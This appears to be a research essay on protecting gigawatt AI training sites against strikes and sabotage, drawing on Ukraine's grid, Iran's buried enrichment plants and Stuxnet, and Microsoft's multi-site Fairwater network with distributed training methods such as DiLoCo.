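Gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large ones, and their order books are so full that a buyer ordering in 2026 can expect to wait until around 2030. Smaller turbines and engines often arrive within two or three years. They burn more fuel per unit of electricity but need less spare capacity as backup. With three 500-megawatt units, a site needs 50 percent extra capacity to lose one and still deliver a gigawatt, while forty 30-megawatt units provide only 20 percent extra and can lose six.

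Ukraine's power stations have fared much worse than its sheltered transformers. Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of the Restoration Agency, estimates that protecting one large thermal plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the ruined reactor at Chornobyl, which he considers unrealistic. The private energy company DTEK believes only air defence can protect such plants from missiles, and concentrates on quick repairs. Russia damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generation between October 2025 and early March 2026, and Ukraine had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts of it, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026).

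A company that leaves the grid to escape its weaknesses has to protect its own power station, which is harder to shield than a substation. It still needs transformers, because generators rarely produce power at the voltage the rest of the site uses. A site with both a grid connection and its own gas plant is in the best position, because an attacker would have to disable two systems that fail in different ways.

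### When data centres leave the grid

Backup power can protect a site while causing trouble for other users of the grid. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips. About 60 data centres switched to their own backup power, as their owners had set them to do, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within a minute and a half.

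Power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using, so frequency and voltage rose. Operators brought both back under control and nobody else lost power. But the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grids, warned in its review that operators had long planned for losing a large power station but much less for losing a large block of customers. In September 2025 it recommended that grid companies study how big data centres behave during disturbances, test them before connecting them, and set requirements for staying connected through brief faults.

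A gigawatt site that shut down under attack would remove about two-thirds as much demand as the Virginia data centres did in 2024. The surrounding grid would probably cope, as the grid there did, but a government ordering a strike couldn't be sure of that, and a regional blackout would be much harder to present as a limited act against one AI project.

### The heat budget

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, or 86.4 trillion joules a day. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries off about 2.4 million joules, so removing the whole day's heat by evaporation takes

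86.4 trillion ÷ 2.4 million = 36 million kilograms,

or 36,000 tonnes of water. Cooling towers need more than this in practice, perhaps a quarter more, because operators have to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

Storing water is fairly easy. A pond 100 metres by 120 metres and 3 metres deep holds a day's supply, and seven of them would last a week. With such a reserve, a site could keep training models while crews repaired a damaged water main.

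Closed systems circulate the same water through the chips and use fans to pass its heat to the outside air. They need very little new water but a lot of air. Each kilogram of air absorbs about 15,000 joules as it warms by 15°C, so removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 66 tonnes of air a second, or nearly 60,000 cubic metres. At a low speed of 3 metres a second, that air needs almost 20,000 square metres of openings, nearly three football pitches.

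An owner can't simply put the cooling equipment in a concrete box, as it could a transformer. A large transformer loses as heat well under 1 percent of the power that passes through it, so its shelter needs only modest ventilation. The coolers have to release the full gigawatt as heat. Walls and screens can stop fragments, and netting can stop some drones, but these barriers have to let air in and out.

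If the coolers stop, water in the pipes can absorb the heat only briefly. A thousand tonnes of water warming by 20°C absorbs a gigawatt for 84 seconds, so an hour would take about 43,000 tonnes. Chips slow down and then switch themselves off before they overheat badly, so a cooling failure usually causes lost time rather than ruined hardware. A fire that spreads soot through the halls, as at Yandex, is more dangerous to the machines.

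### Eleven hours without trading

A cooling failure can stop a data centre even when its computers and power supply are working. This happened by accident over the Thanksgiving holiday in November 2025, when several chillers failed at CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, near Chicago. CME Group, the largest American exchange for futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price), runs its trading from there.

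CME halted trading at about 8:40 p.m. local time on Thursday 27 November. Overnight, engineers restarted some of the chillers at reduced capacity and brought in temporary cooling units. Most futures trading resumed at 7:30 a.m. on Friday, nearly 11 hours after the halt. CME had a backup data centre near New York but didn't move to it, because the first reports suggested a short interruption.

CyrusOne later traced the failure to staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The site had spare chillers, but this one mistake disabled several machines at once, so the halls overheated even though the air outside was close to freezing.

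Losing eleven hours would barely matter to a training run. CME's decision to wait is more relevant, because an AI company whose cooling failed would have to guess how long repairs would take before deciding whether to move its work elsewhere. The temporary units suggest that crews can bring in cooling for an ordinary data centre overnight. But Aurora needs only a small fraction of a gigawatt, and no supplier keeps a gigawatt of portable cooling ready.

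### What to cover and what to copy

The parts that take longest to replace are mostly the easiest to cover, because they are compact and give off little heat. Most of the equipment that has to stand in the open can be replaced within weeks if the owner already has spares. Gas turbines are the main exception, because they are scarce and a gas plant is too large to enclose.

| Part of the site | Can concrete or earth cover it? | Can the owner duplicate it? | What stays exposed |
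|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Yes, against drones and fragments | Yes, but a spare may take years to arrive | Little, except to missiles |
| Relays and control rooms | Yes, underground | Yes, cheaply | Very little |
| Breakers and measuring equipment | Partly | Yes, from stock | Most of the open yard |
| Power lines | Short final stretches, underground | Yes, by a second route | Nearly the whole route |
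| Gas turbines | Only key components | Yes, with many small units | Air intakes, exhausts and the pipeline |
| Stored water and diesel | Yes, in buried tanks | Yes | Supplies from outside |
| Chillers, towers and fans | No, because they need open air | Yes, in separate groups | Nearly all of it |

Following this table would shorten the outage that one raid could cause. A drone that destroyed an unprotected transformer could stop a site for years, whereas damage to the coolers or the open yard might stop it for days or weeks. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, as Russia does in Ukraine.

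If each raid stops the site for 10 days and raids come every 30 days, the site works two-thirds of the time, and a training run that needs 180 days of computing takes 270. The attacker needs nine successful raids to cause that three-month delay. Russia can keep up such raids on Ukraine because the two countries are already at war. A government that tried this against the United States or China would have to expect retaliation long before the ninth raid.

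## Iran's buried enrichment plants

Iran has spent more than twenty years moving its most important uranium centrifuges underground. For most of that time, Israel and the United States have tried to break them, using methods that range from malware to the heaviest bombs ever dropped in war. The UAE and Russia are only now considering burying data centres, so Iran's plants are the best available test of how well burial protects a site against repeated attacks.

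### Two plants at different depths

In natural uranium, 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235, the kind that can fuel a bomb, and the rest are heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, tall cylinders that turn faster than the speed of sound and push the heavier atoms towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades.

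In natural uranium, about 993 of every 1,000 atoms are heavier than uranium-235. To reach 20 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 965 of those heavier atoms. Reaching the 90 percent used in bombs means removing only about 27 more, so a country with a store of uranium at 20 or 60 percent has already done most of the enrichment work.

Natanz, in central Iran, is the larger plant. It may have held up to 15,000 centrifuges, according to The Insider, and mostly made low-enriched uranium, the kind that power reactors use. Its halls lie about eight metres down under thick concrete, and Iran later piled more earth on top. Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, had room for up to 2,700 centrifuges and later became Iran's main site for enriching to 60 percent. Shashank Joshi's *What is the zone of immunity?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI in 2012, put Fordow's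 depth at about 80 metres.

Western and Israeli intelligence agencies discovered Natanz in 2002. Iran also built Fordow in secret, until President Obama revealed it in September 2009. American officials argued that its planned 3,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power station but enough for a bomb or two a year. Iran replied that it wanted a spare plant so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed Natanz. That reason was plausible but convinced few governments. An AI company might one day give the same reason for burying a data centre.

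Juan Zarate, a former senior US Treasury official, called the discovery of Fordow "the final straw" for an administration that had been trying to talk to Tehran, according to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study based partly on interviews with Israeli and American officials. In June 2010 the UN Security Council voted for the strictest sanctions Iran had yet faced, with Russia and China in favour and Brazil and Turkey against. Governments had known for years that Natanz was underground, so depth alone doesn't explain the reaction to Fordow. Iran had also hidden the plant, and its size was better suited to making material for a weapon than fuel for a power station.

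### Stuxnet

The first serious attack on Natanz came through its computers, so the plant's concrete did not protect it. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made the plant's control systems damage its centrifuges. An early version, active by late 2007, took over the monitoring system so that operators noticed nothing, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The Institute, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, thought this version could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to arouse suspicion.

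The Christian Science Monitor reported that Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, its peak until then. By February 2010 Iran had withdrawn about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the machines had broken. Iran's centrifuges often failed, but not usually in such numbers, and Stuxnet could explain why so many did.

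The Institute, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the growth of Iran's uranium stock. But it added that Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. About 9,000 were already installed, around 1,000 had broken in ordinary use, and Stuxnet had perhaps destroyed another 1,000, which would have left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. AI chips are also scarce, so a similar loss could delay an AI company more than one would expect from the number of broken machines.

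The concrete did not stop other sabotage either. Iranian media reported that two transformers blew up and 50 centrifuges broke during the first attempt to enrich uranium at Natanz, in April 2006. Iran later discovered faulty parts bought on the black market. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground halls. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time.

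### Barak's closing window

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, began warning that Iran would enter a "zone of immunity" in less than a year. He defined this, according to CFR, an American think tank, as a point "beyond which Israel might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation".

His reasoning applies to any buried project, and it implies that burial meant to prevent an attack can bring one forward. Force stops working once the project is deep enough or spread over enough sites, so a government that wants to keep force as a last resort has to decide before then whether to attack, even if the project is still years from its goal and talks are still going on.

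How long an attack would remain effective depends on the attacker's weapons. Ronen Bergman, who interviewed Barak for *Will Israel Attack Iran* in January 2012, reported that Israel thought it had about nine months left to attack and that the United States, with its heavier bombs, had about 15. Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while America could "deliver the knockout punch". Each government could therefore think the other was misjudging the urgency.

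Israel had acted on similar reasoning before. In 1979 its agents blew up equipment in France that was meant for an Iraqi reactor, but Iraq repaired the damage within about a year. In June 1981 Israel bombed the reactor just before it was due to be fuelled.

Joshi thought Barak's "zone of immunity" was too vague to guide policy. If "derailing" Iran's programme meant ending it, Iran was already immune, since America's top general had said that an Israeli attack would probably not destroy it. If it meant delaying the programme, Barak had to say by how much. Joshi also found almost no evidence that Iran was still strengthening Fordow. Iran had doubled the number of centrifuges there to 2,140 between May and August 2012, so it was expanding the programme rather than burying it deeper. He concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, partly meant to persuade Israel's allies to tighten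 sanctions.

The allies did tighten their sanctions on Iran, and *Restraining an Ally* gives Israeli pressure some of the credit for those on its oil and central bank. Israel didn't attack, and a 2015 agreement stopped enrichment at Fordow until the deal collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. The shrinking time left for an effective strike made war more likely in 2012, but the allies responded with sanctions, which were less drastic. If a country began burying AI data centres, its rivals might likewise cut off its supplies before they considered bombing.

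### The bombs of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. At Natanz it destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot plant, along with the substation, the main power building and the backup generators. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported this to the agency's board three days later (World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*). He had seen no sign of a direct attack on the underground hall but warned that losing power might have damaged the centrifuges inside.

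The United States joined the attack on 21 June. Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri and dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, which weigh 30,000 pounds (nearly 14 tonnes) each, according to Al Arabiya's *US strikes degraded Iran’s nuclear program by one to two years* (2025). The bomb's heavy steel case drives it into the ground before it explodes. According to published figures, it can reach a depth of about 60 metres, or less in hard rock. Fordow was deeper than that, and the Americans dropped 12 of the 14 bombs there.

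Two days later Grossi could see craters at Fordow but said nobody could yet assess the damage underground. He still expected it to be "very significant" because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration (World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*), which can disable them even if the hall stays standing.

Officials then disagreed in public about how far the bombs had set Iran back. Fortune (2025) reported that, in a leaked first assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency found that Fordow's entrance had collapsed but its underground structure had survived. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". The table combines the agency's estimate, from the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* (2025), with others from the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike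 Iran’s Nuclear Program* and from *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, first assessment | Less than six months | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | "Matter of months" | Time before Iran could enrich uranium again |
| Jeffrey Lewis, Middlebury Institute | Less than a year | Time to make a bomb with what survived |
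| Pentagon | One to two years | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. Iran could take years to rebuild its plants and still be months from a bomb, because it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the war. The Insider's sources thought about 1,000 advanced centrifuges in a small hidden plant could finish enriching it. The longest estimates also came from officials of the governments that had dropped the bombs.

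Later evidence points to heavy damage. The Institute for Science and International Security found that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Five months after the war, the Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* described the main sites as largely destroyed, with little significant activity since. But the uranium seems to have survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites the Institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow.

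Fordow's 80 metres of rock did not protect it from American bombers. But Israel had spent the previous week destroying Iran's air defences, and the bombers met no resistance. A great power with working air defences would be a much harder target.

### The war of 2026 and a deeper mountain

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 but largely spared the old enrichment plants, where little remained to bomb. The IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz but detected no further impact on the plant, according to the Daily Maverick (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported the Institute's finding that the attackers had concentrated on sites where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon.

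They also left alone a site that Western governments call Pickaxe Mountain, beside Natanz. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and Iran announced that it would build the replacement inside a mountain. FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, puts the new halls deeper than Fordow and possibly beyond the reach of air strikes. Threats and attacks have tended to drive the programme deeper, since Iran built Fordow because it feared an attack on Natanz and started digging at Pickaxe after sabotage.

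Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at the mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reported that Iran was raising and hardening the entrances. Bermudez could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside, but suggested that the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium, six years after Iran announced the project.

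Depth is only one reason the site remains untouched. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, argued that an attack would need proof of nuclear work there and a new stock of American bombs. The GBU-57 is scarce, only the B-2 can deliver it, and prototype work on its successor should run until late 2028, according to TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*. Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) claims that no available weapon can destroy the site, but Press TV belongs to the Iranian state. The Pentagon is already testing munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026), so a depth that protects a site today may not protect it in future.

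Donald Trump has threatened to bomb the mountain several times since July but has not yet done so. He still had not ruled it out on 3 November, according to Sputnik's *Trump Again Does Not Rule Out US Strikes on Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Barak's argument applies again, because the entrances grow stronger each month and the president has to decide whether to act first.

The bombing has also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the war began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. No inspector has returned to any of the bombed sites. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling"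 in November, and Iran's nuclear chief insisted that the agency condemn the strikes before any inspections, according to Israel National News' *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (2026). A state that bombed a rival's AI project might also lose its best way of finding out what the rival did next.

### From megawatts to a gigawatt

A country could hide the last stage of making bomb fuel in a basement, but a frontier training run uses too much power to hide there. If each of Fordow's 2,700 centrifuges needed one kilowatt, including its share of pumps and cooling, the plant would draw 2.7 megawatts. That is probably an overestimate, and a gigawatt training site would still draw about 370 times as much. A small hidden plant that could finish Iran's bomb fuel would need about one megawatt. At the biggest American sites, a megawatt powers roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents,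 which is about as much computing as Yandex's three supercomputers and far too little to train a leading model.

An attack like the one on Natanz's power supply would also work against a data centre, which would be more exposed to it because even a buried one depends on the surface for both power and cooling. At a gigawatt site, water that warms by 20°C as it cools the chips would have to flow at about 12 tonnes a second. A few wide pipes could carry that through rock, but they would end at the same exposed coolers that an ordinary site has. Burial would protect the chips, which are the most expensive part, but an attacker could still easily shut the site down.

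Chips would probably survive a near miss better than centrifuges, because they have no fast-spinning parts and engineers have long known how to protect electronics from shaking. The American command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, built in the 1960s, stands on more than 1,000 steel springs. A bomb that broke every centrifuge in a hall might leave many servers repairable.

AI developers can also protect their finished work more easily than Iran can, because they can keep copies of a model. Some of Iran's enriched uranium, which can't be copied, may now lie under rubble. In both cases, technical knowledge survives an attack. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* observes that Iran's "does not go away" when someone bombs the plant.

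Chips go out of date much faster than centrifuges. Iran's basic centrifuge derives from a 1970s design, and Iran was still running thousands of them in 2025. An AI company that keeps chips for five years has to replace a fifth of them each year, even if it isn't expanding. A gigawatt site holds about 6,000 racks, so in a buried site more than 1,000 new ones would have to go through the tunnels every year, along with spare parts and installers. An enemy could stop these replacements by blocking the entrances, even if the existing chips kept working, and each delivery would give saboteurs another opportunity.

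Burying a site also protects some countries better than others, because only the United States is known to have a bomb like the GBU-57 and a stealth bomber to carry it. An American data centre under 30 metres of rock might be safe from anything but a nuclear weapon, while a Chinese one would be vulnerable to the GBU-57 even at Fordow's depth. If both countries buried their data centres, the United States would gain more protection for less effort, and China might well resent that.

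### Data centres already underground

Several companies already run data centres underground, mostly in spaces that were already excavated. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof has used a Cold War bunker under 30 metres of granite in Stockholm since 2008, but it has only about 1,200 square metres of floor. The Lefdal mine in Norway is far larger. Its operator has advertised up to 120,000 square metres of space and more than 200 megawatts of capacity, and in 2025 Norway put its national supercomputer there, with 304 Nvidia AI processors. Both sites were cheap to convert because most of the digging was already done, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a new cavern.

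Tencent, the Chinese internet company, dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou province and planned them for 300,000 servers. Ordinary servers in that number would draw about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the power of a gigawatt site. The first part reportedly opened in 2018, about a year after work began. That is much faster than Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate implies, though a hillside tunnel is easier to build than a deep cavern. Such a tunnel would probably be enough for an owner worried about drones.

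Oil storage caverns are a better guide to the cost of deeper digging. Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns lie 130 metres below the surface, deeper than Fordow. Their first phase provided 1.47 million cubic metres of storage for S$950 million, about $760 million at the time. Microsoft's Fairwater buildings in Wisconsin have about 111,000 square metres under their roofs. Rooms ten metres high over that area would take up 1.1 million cubic metres, so the whole site would fit in the caverns built in that first phase.

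A data centre needs far more than an oil tank does, including ventilation, power lines and safe exits. Even if these made the space five times as expensive, it would cost less than $4 billion, about a tenth of the $38 billion price of a gigawatt site. Excavation alone therefore can't explain why Hendrycks and colleagues expect burial to raise the total into the hundreds of billions.

Their argument about time is stronger. The Singapore caverns took about seven years. If the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, a cavern sized to match the record when digging began, and dug in only two and a half years, would open with an eighth of the power of the largest site above ground. A company in a race would keep training its best models on the surface while it waited, where a rival could still reach them.

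## Training one model across distant sites: Microsoft's Fairwater network

A company that can't wait years for a cavern could spread its chips over several ordinary sites far apart, as the UAE is considering for its Abu Dhabi campus. Copies of data are useful at any site, but spare chips protect a training project only if those that survive an attack can keep training the same model. That depends mostly on the links between the sites.

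### One step of training

A model consists of parameters, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. In synchronous training every site holds a complete copy of the list, and each step goes like this:

1. Each site takes a different share of a batch of text, runs it through its copy of the model and measures the errors in the predictions.
2. Each site works out an update, which gives the direction and distance to move every parameter to reduce those errors.
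3. The sites send one another their updates and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

If *M* sites compute updates g₁ to g_M from equal shares of the batch, each site changes its parameters θ by the rule

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) ÷ *M*,

where η sets the size of the step. A single site processing the whole batch would get the same average, so splitting the work does no harm to the model.

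The drawback is that one slow part holds up the whole job while the other chips sit idle, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Google Cloud likewise warns that a single stalled machine can stop an entire synchronous run.

Chips inside one site also split the model among them, so they exchange partial results thousands of times a minute. Engineers keep that traffic within the site and send only finished updates over long distances, once per training step.

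### Wisconsin and Atlanta

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new site in Atlanta to the one it was building in Wisconsin. Both follow its Fairwater design, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. Microsoft expects these sites and others under construction to train models together, cutting the time for some jobs from months to weeks.

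Microsoft has set aside 120,000 miles of optical fibre for the network, some of it new and some bought years ago. It probably counted each strand in a cable separately, as the industry often does. By that count, one cable of about 170 strands from Wisconsin to Atlanta would account for the full 120,000 miles.

Microsoft chose distant sites because it needed more land and electricity than one place could easily supply. It doesn't mention attacks, so any protection against them is a by-product. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the sites can switch between training and other work, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, expects them to do so. He also said in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Satya Nadella* that Microsoft could "literally run a training job with all of them getting aggregated".

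Microsoft made its announcement before the Wisconsin site was operating (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*). It finished its first data centre there in June 2026, by which time it had started a second and the village of Mount Pleasant had approved up to 15 (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). In October, village planners backed a revision with fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet of space (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*), nearly five times the floor area of the three buildings Microsoft described in 2025.

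Microsoft doesn't seem to have named a model that the two sites trained together. The network is therefore good evidence that a rich company thinks such a system is worth building, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

### Bandwidth and distance

If a model has a trillion parameters and each update uses two bytes per parameter, every exchange is two trillion bytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries one terabit a second takes 16 seconds to send that much data, and one that carries 400 terabits a second takes 0.04 seconds.

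Distance also adds delay, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. A signal would need about 11 milliseconds to go from Wisconsin to Atlanta and back through a straight cable.

The table assumes that each step takes 5 seconds of computing and that the chips wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next step.

| Link speed (terabits a second) | Time to send 16 terabits | Time with the 11-millisecond trip | Share of time the chips spend computing |
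|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 seconds | 16.01 seconds | 24% |
| 10 | 1.6 seconds | 1.61 seconds | 76% |
| 400 | 0.04 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 seconds | 0.013 seconds | 99.7% |

Sites on opposite coasts of the United States would lose only a few hundredths of a second per training step, so an owner could put them much further apart than Amazon's availability zones. But the links between them need very high bandwidth. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to connect its main AI regions at more than 300 terabits a second, with room to expand beyond 10,000.

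The higher figure makes sense if models keep growing. Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Sending a 1,600-terabit update for a model with 100 trillion parameters would take more than 5 seconds at 300 terabits a second and 0.16 seconds at 10,000.

### What Google and OpenAI do

Google was training models across sites before Microsoft announced its network. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes the head of Google's cloud business as saying that Gemini trained across multiple sites, and describes the method as synchronous. Google hasn't made clear how many sites it used for the first Gemini or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. If they were neighbouring buildings, one raid could have hit them all.

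In April 2026 Google Cloud said it could connect 134,000 of its AI chips, known as TPUs, in one data centre and more than a million across several sites in a single training cluster. A million chips would fill at least eight such data centres. Google was describing a product, though, and the announcement doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on that many chips.

OpenAI has also used more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems such methods create, cites GPT-4.5 as an example of one company coordinating training across many sites. Nvidia has tested the idea over a known distance. In 2025 it trained a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

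### The price of a ten-gigawatt run

Epoch AI also worked out what it would take to train one model on 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Its plan used sites near gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, joined by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read). At 1.1 billion tokens per step, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days leaves a little under 5 seconds per step. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second per step for the exchange, which would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent, or 5 days.

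At 6,000 terabits a second, sending the update takes 0.19 seconds and the trip around the ring adds 0.024 seconds, so the exchange fits. Buying and burying the fibre would cost about $290 million, and the switches another $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for the buildings. The racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

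Researchers made this calculation to find out whether a power shortage in any one place would stop AI from growing, and nobody has built the network. Microsoft's spending has been much higher. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that the company had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, though the deals presumably cover much more than one ring. Even $10 billion would be only about 4 percent of the cost of a ten-gigawatt project.

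Dispersal has other drawbacks that Epoch AI's price leaves out. Each site needs its own permits, builders, grid connection and guards. Microsoft's first data centre in Wisconsin took about 10,000 construction workers to build and employs about 550 people full time, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Five like it would need about 2,750 permanent staff, all of whom the owner would have to vet. Every site also holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief could target any of the five.

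### Exchanging less often

Sites with slower links can still train together if they exchange updates less often. Google DeepMind's method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), lets each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then send the difference between the copy it started with and the one it has now. The sites average these differences and apply the average to a shared model, from which they all start the next round.

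Besides averaging the sites' changes to the model, DiLoCo carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, which greatly improved the models in DeepMind's tests. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result is not exactly what a single site would have produced.

If the sites exchanged data every 24 steps, training the trillion-parameter model would require sending an average of 0.67 terabits per step. A one-terabit-per-second link could carry that in 0.67 seconds, while the chips would spend 5 seconds computing each step. In synchronous training, the same link would leave the chips idle three-quarters of the time.

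In the original DiLoCo, all the sites still had to stop together and send everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) divided the model into pieces and sent them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) then removed the need for groups of chips to wait for one another. Each group trains at its own pace and sends pieces to a central synchroniser, which waits briefly, merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back. If a group fails, the synchroniser leaves it out and the others carry on.

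They tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the whole system. Split into eight groups, the chips did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for synchronous training that could regroup after failures. The same run would therefore take about half as long again with synchronous training. The real runs behind these figures used only around a thousand chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Those models did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

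Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Existing connections between data centres can reach these speeds. In the paper's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the ordinary internet, which anyone with enough chips could join. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept a running record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next update.

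The table shows the scores that Lidin and colleagues measured for the main internet runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, from 2023, in ordinary clusters on about twice as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Over the internet | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | In a cluster | 41.7% |
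| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | Over the internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Over the internet | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | In a cluster | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on five of the seven tests in the comparison, though differences in training data make it hard to tell how much of the gap the training method caused. The bigger doubt is whether the method works at frontier scale. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, which is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run in 2025. Douillard and colleagues found that their method does better relative to ordinary training as models grow, but nobody has published a frontier model trained this way.

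Some work is easier to spread across sites. Companies now use much of their computing to have models practise on problems and to generate training data, and copies of a model can do that separately and send back only the results. An attack on the links between sites would therefore interrupt only part of a modern project. Epoch AI left practice and data generation out of its ten-gigawatt plan to test the hardest case.

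### Losing two sites out of five

If a company trains a model on five equal sites and an enemy destroys two, the other three have 60 percent of the chips, so the remaining work takes 5/3, or 1.67, times as long. The same *n*/(*n* − *k*) rule determined how much capacity Yandex needed, except that a training project can accept a delay instead of building more capacity.

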